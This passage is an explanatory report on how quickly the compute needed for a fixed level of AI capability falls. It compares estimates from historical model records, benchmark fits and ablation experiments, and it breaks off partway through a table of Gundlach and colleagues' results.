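# How fast AI models become more efficient, and how many more copies the same chips can run each year

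## Training, running and what counts as an efficiency gain

Each year developers find ways to run an AI model of a given ability with less computation, so the same chips can run several times more copies of an equally capable model than they could a year earlier. A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task. Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. If copies can do some of an employee's work, those in a data centre form a kind of workforce, which can grow even without new chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the growth of this "AI population" at about 25-fold a year, including the effect of new chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues note in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that if computing resources cannot keep growing, the efficiency of running models limits the growth of AI labour.

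The claim is that a given level of ability gets cheaper once some model has reached it. The usual name for this is catch-up progress. This year's best model often still costs more to run than last year's, because developers also use larger models and run them for longer on each answer.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, on average about three quarters of a word. In the text collection used for training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. The program contains a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, and these strengths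 make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters.

Training sets the parameters. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce output, with its parameters fixed. It needs far less hardware at a time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a single running instance of a frontier model, one of the most capable at its date, uses a few dozen chips.

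The cost of both activities follows from the number of parameters. To process one token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which engineers count computation) per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes. Training has a further stage. Having made its forward pass through the network, the chip works backwards to find how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. In How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter by engineers from Google DeepMind, the derivation shows why this backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one. For each matrix multiplication on the way forward there are two on the way back, one to work out the changes to that layer's parameters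 and one to pass the error on to the layer before. The sum is 2N + 4N = 6N per token. With D training tokens, the two rules of thumb are:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

Inference compute ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

Both rules leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. It typically took less than 10% of the total compute for the models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. By the textbook's arithmetic, attention dominates a large model's training compute only when the text is longer than about 64,000 tokens. An AI agent working through a large codebase can exceed that length, and 2N then underestimates the compute per token.

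For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks, N in these rules must count only the active parameters. If a model uses 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, it does the same amount of arithmetic per token as a 40-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters every time.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each token of output takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training lasts 100 days, and the developer then uses the same chips for inference. If the chips perform as many FLOP per second as in training, they can process 6 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. At 10 tokens per second per copy, that is about 69,000 copies running at once. An equally capable model with 50 billion parameters would need half as much compute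 per token, so the same chips could run about 139,000 copies.

That example is too optimistic in two ways. Chips usually do much less arithmetic per second when generating text than when training, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. The new model may also need more tokens to do the same job. A model half the size that writes three times as many tokens to reach an answer uses one and a half times the computation, so the same chips do the work of fewer copies.

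### Efficiency at a fixed capability

Bengio and colleagues call one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with either less training compute or less inference compute. "The same performance" usually means the same score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* defines the terms used for training, which are fairly settled. Suppose last year's methods needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 70% on some benchmark and this year's need 2 × 10²⁴. The compute efficiency gain is then 4. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain, so a developer who still uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 32 × 10²⁴, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result. If the developer also doubles the physical compute, effective compute rises to 64 × 10²⁴,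 which is eight times last year's starting point, with a factor of 4 from better methods and a factor of 2 from more computation.

This calculation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Some methods save a larger proportion in larger training runs, so a fourfold gain from one of them applies only at a particular size.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, poses a different problem. The small model reaches a given score with a fraction of the usual training compute, which is a large efficiency gain by the definition above. But the *Gradient Updates* essay points out that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation does not let the developer use another 10²⁵ FLOP to surpass that run's results. The usual accounts also leave out the compute used to train the larger model. This matters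 less for counting copies, because the small model takes little compute to run regardless of how much went into the larger one.

Training gains and running gains are separate, and they can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes the simplest way to trade one for the other, which is to train a smaller model on more data and requires no new technique. Suppose the earlier invented model with 50 billion parameters matched the larger one because it was trained on 5 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Its training took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter more than the larger model's, but each token of output takes half as much compute.

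A real improvement in training methods normally makes models cheaper to run as well, but how much cheaper is less clear. If developers increase parameters and data in step, training compute (6ND) grows with the square of the model's size, an approximation that Gundlach and colleagues also use. On that rule, a method that cuts the training compute for some ability fourfold gives a model half as large, and so twice as many copies. The Forethought essay assumes a much larger saving, in which doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of inference at an established level of ability. A tenfold gain in training would then allow about ten times as many copies, compared with about three times under the first rule, so the rate of progress in training can't be used directly as the growth rate of copies.

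### Halving times and yearly factors

Some authors give a halving time, the period in which the computation or cost for a fixed capability falls by half. Others give a yearly factor, or a percentage fall per quarter. Converting between them takes one formula:

Yearly factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

The exponent is the number of halvings in a year. A halving time of 16 months gives an exponent of 0.75 and a yearly gain of 2^0.75, or about 1.7 times. Eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times, and 3.5 months gives about 11 times. If the cost instead falls by 47% in a quarter, 53% of it remains. After four such quarters, 0.53⁴, or 7.9%, remains, and dividing 1 by 0.079 gives a yearly gain of about 13 times.

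| Rate as given | Yearly factor | Cost left after one year | Factor after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months | 1.7× | 59% | 4.8× |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 35% | 23× |
| Halving every 3.5 months | 11× | 9% | about 1,250× |
| Falling 47% a quarter | 13× | 8% | about 2,000× |

The last column shows why these numbers need care, since seemingly small differences in halving time compound. After three years, a halving time of 3.5 months gives more than fifty times the gain of a halving time of 8 months.

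The same formula works for growth, with doubling times in place of halving times. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, lists the training compute of frontier language models as growing 5× a year and as doubling every 5.2 months, which are the same rate. It also lists the rate as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, meaning a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5.

### Software, chips and margins

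A buyer may get more copies this year than last because of better software, better chips, more chips or a seller who accepts a thinner profit margin. Only the software gains count as algorithmic efficiency, and only they are relevant to how many more copies the same chips can run.

Better chips do more arithmetic per dollar. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at launch in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year.

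Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, but strictly speaking this comes from a bigger budget rather than better use of the old one. Statistics on computing power often combine growth in the number of chips with improvements in the chips themselves. The dashboard's figure for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which grows 2.5× a year, includes both. The two can be separated in an example from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. More chips account for a factor of 1.65 and better chips for the remaining 1.2.

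Both the company that sells access to a model and the company that sells the chips take a margin. Nvidia's is relatively high. If Nvidia cut its prices, measured performance per dollar would rise without any change to the chips.

Software gains can't be perfectly separated from chip gains either. Newer chips can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, but this saves nothing until someone adapts the model to use them. Arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to a chip's capacity for running models. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6×.

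Treating a fall in price as an efficiency gain can make a forecast far too high. An invented company, for example, owns enough chips to run 1,000 copies of a model. Over the next year, software halves the computing power each copy needs, chips deliver 1.5 times as much performance per dollar, and sellers cut their margins enough to lower prices by a further factor of 1.33. The market price of running a copy therefore falls by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.33 = 4. The company also doubles its spending on chips, and since each dollar buys 1.5 times the performance, its computing power triples. The correct growth factor is the software gain times the growth in computing power, 2 × 3, which gives 6,000 copies. Multiplying the fourfold price drop by 3 instead gives 12,000. That counts the better chips twice, once in the price and once in the computing power, and it includes the thinner margins, which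 do not make the company's chips run anything faster. After three such years, the correct forecast is 216,000 copies and the mistaken one is 1.7 million.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gets its 25-fold figure this way, multiplying a fall of about 10× a year in the price of a given level of performance by growth of about 2.5× a year in the computing power available for inference. The overlap doesn't refute the figure, because the essay also supports the 10× with an argument from the growth of effective training compute. But the price fall can't serve as the efficiency term until someone removes the effects of changes in chips and profit margins.

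Published rates of efficiency gain range from about 2× to more than 50× a year, largely because they measure different things. Records of trained models measure training compute, while model sizes, serving speeds and prices each reflect a different part of what it takes to run a model. The estimates also start from different levels of ability and cover different years, and either choice can change the result severalfold.

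## Estimates from records of trained models

Researchers can use the hundreds of language models that developers have trained since 2012 to measure progress in training. They need each model's release date, training compute and performance score. If a model from 2025 gets the same score as one from 2023 with a tenth of the compute, the methods or the data improved in between. This evidence is observational, because developers decided for their own reasons which models to train and how much compute to give each. Those decisions can distort the result.

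Records of trained models don't list efficiency, so researchers infer efficiency gains from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity the same way, by subtracting what extra labour and capital would have produced from the growth in output. With both methods, any mistake about the inputs ends up in the estimate.

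In the simplest version, the researcher picks a score, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through a graph of their compute against their release dates. If a score first took 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer reached it with 10²³ FLOP two years later, the compute needed fell tenfold, or about 3.2× a year.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that the choice of target score can change the estimated rate by a factor of about ten. An early method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. But it might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, and then better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

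The alternative is to fit one equation, relating performance to compute and date, to all the models at once, so that the researcher doesn't have to choose a score. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains in the essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that this in effect averages over many scores, but it requires a lot of data and assumes a particular relationship between performance and scale that is unlikely to be exactly right.

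### Image recognition, then language

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu introduced the statistical approach in 2022, using models that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 4 to 25 months, or 8× to 1.4× a year. OpenAI had earlier estimated a halving time of 16 months, using a single fixed score.

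In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text and produced the most widely used figure in this field, usually rounded to 3× a year. They collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. They had all the data the equation needs for 231 of these models. To stop a few papers with many models from dominating, they kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

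The study scores each model by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token in passages from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. Researchers have reported results on these texts for many years, so a model from 2012 can be compared with one from 2023. Few question-and-answer benchmarks stay useful for that long.

Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law, an equation that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 to predict a model's loss from its size and its training data:

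L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and α determines how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. The third term is the equivalent for finite data. A and B are constants.

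The equation so far has no date in it, so a model of a given size and dataset would score the same in 2013 as in 2023. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The rates a and b say how fast developers learn to do more with each parameter and each token. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two gains multiply and their rates add up, which gives:

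Halving time = ln 2 / (a + b)

If a + b is 0.99 per year, for example, the halving time is 0.7 years, or 8.4 months, which was the preprint's result. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. They mostly dropped E because they could not estimate it reliably from the data.

The published uncertainty depends on which version of the paper one reads. The preprint gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year, and this covers only the team's preferred equation. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months for the preferred equation, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. But the headline there comes from pooling the results of many versions of the equation, which gives a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. (The text calls this a 95% interval in one place and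 a 90% interval in another.) The wide interval therefore includes doubt about which equation is right. Ho has also attributed the widening to updated data. Since nobody knows the right equation, the wide interval is the better one to use. The paper's abstract rounds it to 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a range of 1.5× to 64× a year. (Without the rounding, the fast end would be about 130×.)

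As a check, the team also estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell. It halved every 11.7 months for the score of Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, and every 16.6 months for the score of a later model called ALiBi. These are efficiency gains of 2.0× and 1.7× a year, noticeably slower than the headline estimate but within its wide interval.

Despite the fast rate, Ho and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in models to scale. They extrapolate that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They also divided the improvement using Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. This attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scale and 5–40% to better methods. The share from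 methods fell from about 32% of the progress between a 2012 network and an early transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) in 2018 to about 7% of the progress between that transformer and GPT-3. The team found no sign that methods were improving more slowly after 2018, so the more likely reason for the fall is that developers began spending far more on compute.

The 22,000× figure calls for some caution because Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000× between any two models in their data. Such a gain would have been hard to observe, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to make the comparison.

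### From text prediction to benchmarks

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of ability. It also misses gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions, use tools or reason through problems. Estimates from benchmark scores capture some of these gains and have mostly been higher.

Their main obstacle is that benchmarks wear out. A test that was too hard for every model two years ago may now be too easy to tell the best ones apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Every model gets a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty, chosen to fit 1,324 known scores as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. A second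 equation then relates capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b (unrelated to the b above) represents the quality of the methods and data. To measure k, the researchers needed models of different sizes that shared the same methods and data. Only three families had enough public information, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. On average, k was 0.168 across these families. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

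k is in the exponent, so small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 value of 0.20 gives about 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12 gives about 20×. The full range across families is 1× to 50×, and it rests on only twelve models. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives 2.7× to 3.5×, but the researchers expect this to be too low because it counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. Drawing lines through models of similar capability gives a median of about 10×, with individual lines ranging from 2× to 400×. A simple regression gives 20×. The same dataset therefore supports central estimates from about 3× to 20× a year, depending on choices that all look reasonable.

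### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch AI's compute figures and an index of benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It calculates a separate rate for each level of the index. The median rate is 16× a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement is about 60×. Overall, Scher expects 20× in the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

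Scher means these figures to describe only catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models if compute stopped growing. It's much harder to measure. Comparing the methods of 2012 and 2025 at the frontier would require knowing what a 2012 network would have achieved with 2025 amounts of compute, and nobody has trained such a network.

Catching up may well be easier than moving ahead, because once a leading model exists, other developers can distil smaller models from it and know that the goal is possible. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) finds a similar contrast in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, fell 50-fold. But compute explained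 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for counting copies of an existing level of ability. Forecasting how quickly AI would improve on a fixed stock of chips requires the frontier rate, and using 60× for that would be a serious mistake.

Comparisons of single pairs of models give lower estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and scores in other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. One pair is limited evidence, and gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before answering, which GPT-3 did not. But the comparison spans five years,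 so an unusual model would distort it less than it would a trend measured over a few months.

| Estimate | Method | Fall in training compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation fitted to text prediction | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Equation fitted to benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines at fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |
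| MIRI, 2025 | Lines at fixed index score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (around a best guess of 20×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025, as listed by Epoch AI | Fitted equation | 3× | 2× to 40× |

### Amodei's 4× a year

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that companies regularly find "compute multipliers", innovations that let a developer reach the same result for less money. Most cut the cost by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a rare few by about 10. In 2020 his team estimated that efficiency was improving by 1.68× a year, which halves the compute needed for the same result every 16 months. He guessed that by 2025 the rate was about 4× a year.

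Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the 4× yearly rate measures better methods. Over seven years, it would compound to about 16,000×. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that learning algorithms have probably improved by less than 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a company's chips might run at 60% of their peak speed during training, then drop to 40% when the company buys more chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck. If its engineers restore the figure to 60%, Amodei might call that a 1.5× gain in efficiency. But an outsider who multiplies growth in chips by growth in efficiency would already have assumed that the new chips work as well as the old ones, and so would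 count the 1.5× twice.

The same can happen with the gain from chips that use fewer bits per number. The engineers who adapt the training program see it as a software improvement, while everyone else sees it as a hardware improvement.

This is a guess about what Amodei counted, and Byrnes, who has never trained a large language model, says the figure confuses him. Amodei may also have meant that 4× is a recent rate, in which case the 16,000× doesn't follow. But Amodei's wording gives Byrnes some support. He says that new generations of hardware have the same effect as a compute multiplier, and that the old figure of 1.68× left out hardware and "efficiency", just before he gives the new one. The 4× may therefore include better chips, so it is weak support for the estimates in the table.

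Byrnes also estimates the gains for a small model, GPT-2. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. It costs $73, or about 600 times less, with nanochat, a training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Byrnes roughly splits this gain into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the program to the chips and 8× from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year.

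### Missing compute and short lines

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their closed models. A trend line for the compute needed to reach a fixed score therefore starts from the first model whose compute outsiders can estimate, which may not be the first model to reach that score. If a closed model reached it earlier with less compute, the line starts too late and too high, and progress looks faster than it was. If the missing model is from the end of the period and used little compute, progress looks slower than it was.

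Most lines pass through only a few models, so one unusual release can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, times a year. But the gap arose because Grok 4 had used a lot of compute for what it could do, not because efficiency improved that much in a month. One of Scher's lines gives 30,000× a year. Because of such outliers, Epoch AI advises looking at the median of the lines.

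Data on more models would help less than one might hope, because compute has grown so steadily that a model's date closely predicts its compute. The most useful additions would be models that used unusually little or unusually much compute for their year. In an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, its research team explained that such models are scarce because techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, so developers have little reason to use them in small models.

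Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, so that its score rises more than its general ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing the same models' capability on tests that leading companies report in their announcements and on tests that they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported tests. Frontier models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the gap is less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large. Tuning probably inflates the estimates a little, but it would need to have a much larger effect to explain the difference between 3× and 20×.

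Post-training is a bigger gap. The 2024 study leaves it out and so misses any gains from it. Studies that use benchmarks err in the opposite direction, because post-training raises the scores but most of its compute is missing from the records. They therefore underestimate the training compute of models that used a lot of it in post-training. Outsiders have too little data to say which error is larger.

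### Differences between laboratories

Ho worries most about an objection to the equation in his 2024 study, which assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, as if every developer in a given year had equally good methods and data. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption is false and that the error may be large.

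The problem comes from how the equation separates time from scale. For data, it divides the yearly fall in loss, with the amount of data held constant, by β, which measures how strongly the loss responds to more data. If the estimate of β is too small, progress looks too fast. The estimate will be wrong if better laboratories systematically use more or less data than their rivals.

Estimates of progress can be too low or too high if the quality of a company's methods is related to the size of its datasets. A company that is good at handling data may also have better methods, so the best methods go with the largest datasets. The equation then attributes to data some of the gains that came from methods, and underestimates progress. Alternatively, a company with better methods may already be ahead of its rivals and see no need for a very large dataset. Large datasets then go with worse methods,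 so the equation underestimates the value of data and overestimates progress.

Whitfill finds some evidence for the second case. Controlled experiments, which hold the methods constant, give a β of about 0.37, while the fit in the 2024 study gives about 0.04. Because the growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and training would become about 12% more efficient each year.

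Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the difference and attributed it to the scale of the models in their data. But in Whitfill's simulations, even a moderate correlation between data and quality of methods distorted the estimate substantially. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 produced 16.5%.

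The study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues partly tests the assumption of equal software, because its equation gives each major developer its own level of efficiency. Microsoft's models get about 60 times as much out of their compute as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times as much, so the assumption is plainly wrong. Even with these differences accounted for, the progress that all developers shared raised efficiency 7.5× between the study's first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.4× a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

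This is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't remove the bias within each company. Mertens and colleagues find that, within companies, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. They also find a weak, statistically insignificant tendency for developers of smaller models to be more efficient. If this tendency is real, it would make progress look faster than it is.

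Ho accepts the criticism. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, he called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his paper. He still believes that training becomes several times more efficient each year, because different methods, comparisons of individual pairs of models, and statements from AI companies all support this. His argument is fair but weaker than it sounds, because most of the methods use the same kind of records and could all share the bias that Whitfill describes.

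Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Most of the increase over 3× seems to come from post-training. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, an earlier survey of such estimates, he guessed that recent progress in text prediction alone was somewhat below 3× a year. He is uneasy about how large his 10× estimate is, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is almost six years older but not that different in design. Ho thinks better training data accounts for much of the gain, along with a few methods whose benefits grow with scale.

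If developers increase parameters and data in proportion, the number of copies rises with the square root of training efficiency. Ho's guess would then mean that the same chips can run about 3.2 times as many copies each year, and his range would mean 1.4 to 7 times as many.

Later papers still use these estimates. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* used the 6× from the benchmark study. In August, *The Closing Window* cited a range of 3× to 60×, and in October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* based its starting rate partly on the halving times of 8.4 months for language and 9 months for images. Larger databases alone won't resolve the disagreement, because developers will still have chosen how much compute to use. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the methods or the compute at random, or a search for cases where something outside a developer's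 control changed how much compute it used.

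## Estimates from experiments that retrain models

In an experiment, researchers choose each model's methods and compute, which avoids the main weakness of the historical records. They train one model with an old method and another with a new one, stop both at the same level of performance, and compare the compute used. If nothing else differs, the new method caused the saving. In an ablation, they retrain a modern model without one of its innovations and measure how much more compute it needs.

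AI developers run such tests routinely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of progressively larger models on which the developer tries out every proposed change to the training recipe. A change is worth adopting only if it saves compute reliably at every size and doesn't make training unstable or hurt other test results. A company can use these tests to measure how much compute each change saves, but estimating the whole field's yearly rate of improvement requires retraining models from many years.

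### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

OpenAI's halving time of 16 months for image recognition comes from an early study of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The target was the performance of AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. When allowed five guesses, AlexNet named the object in 79.1% of ImageNet's test photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the training operations each used to match that accuracy. By OpenAI's figures, AlexNet needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while EfficientNet, released in 2019, needed about 6 × 10¹⁵, or 44 times less.

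They could also see what produced the gains. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half as many operations. ShuffleNet v2, from a year earlier, had a total gain of 25×, from 4.5× fewer passes and 5.5× fewer operations per pass.

Even here, the result depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet's designers trained it for 90 passes through the training data, but it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×, though the yearly rate would have fallen only from 1.7× to 1.6×.

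Hernandez and Brown also roughly compared how much compute models need to run, which few later studies have done. The compute needed to classify a photograph as well as AlexNet fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months. At a higher level of accuracy, it halved every 13 months. If running efficiency had risen only with the square root of training efficiency, the compute would have halved about every 32 months. So in image recognition, running efficiency improved about as much as training efficiency. This gives some support to forecasts of many copies, but it rests on two comparisons, and ShuffleNet's designers built it to run on phones with little compute.

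The study's evidence is weaker on what caused the efficiency gains. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations and otherwise relied on what each network's designers said had caused them, though they noted that designers have an incentive to emphasise what is new in their work.

### Removing innovations one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough attempt to find what made language models more efficient. They tried to identify which innovations made up the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from historical records.

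The researchers began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards. They then replaced its modern components with older ones and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Newer method | What it changes | Compute saved |
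|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | When the network rescales its internal numbers | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | under 1.05× |

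These gains are small, and they don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted the normalisation, word-order encoding, internal function and schedule all at once, they measured a 1.33× loss of efficiency, whereas multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55×. (Another analysis of the same training runs gives 2.7×, still less than predicted.) They compare this to putting a 1910s engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than the original 1910s car did because its other parts don't suit the engine, which makes the modern engine look more valuable than it was. Multiplying a list of published gains overestimates progress for the same reason. The team also found that papers introducing a method report much larger gains from it than later papers that test it alongside others.

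Measuring from the kind of network that preceded the transformer raised the total to only 7.9×. For innovations they couldn't easily test, the team took estimates from other research: at most 2× for mixture-of-experts models, about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens and about 3× for better datasets. Even with these, the total stays below 100×, which leaves a factor of more than 200 in the 22,000× unexplained at this scale.

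### A gap that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that some innovations reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. To test this, they compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read, while a transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 11 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text, and spent equal effort tuning each.

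On a graph of loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, each design's loss falls along a roughly straight line. The horizontal distance between two designs' lines at a given loss is the compute efficiency gain. Most innovations shift the line to the left without changing its slope, so they reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The team found this for the choice between AdamW and SGD, and for the combined improvements to the transformer since 2017. But the transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's, so the gain from switching to the transformer grows with compute. The gain was 7.9× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29× at a stricter loss target.

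Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent change, a correction to how developers balanced model size against data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on making the model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow equally. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models. It did little harm at that size, but the waste grew as developers scaled up. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction using the two scaling laws, without training models to measure it, and put it at 3.7× for the compute of a 2023 frontier model. The correction should have cut running costs too, because at that scale it gives a smaller model for the same training compute.

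They then extended both lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2023. The first version of the paper, which most discussions cite, and the revised version give different totals:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3× | 7.9× |
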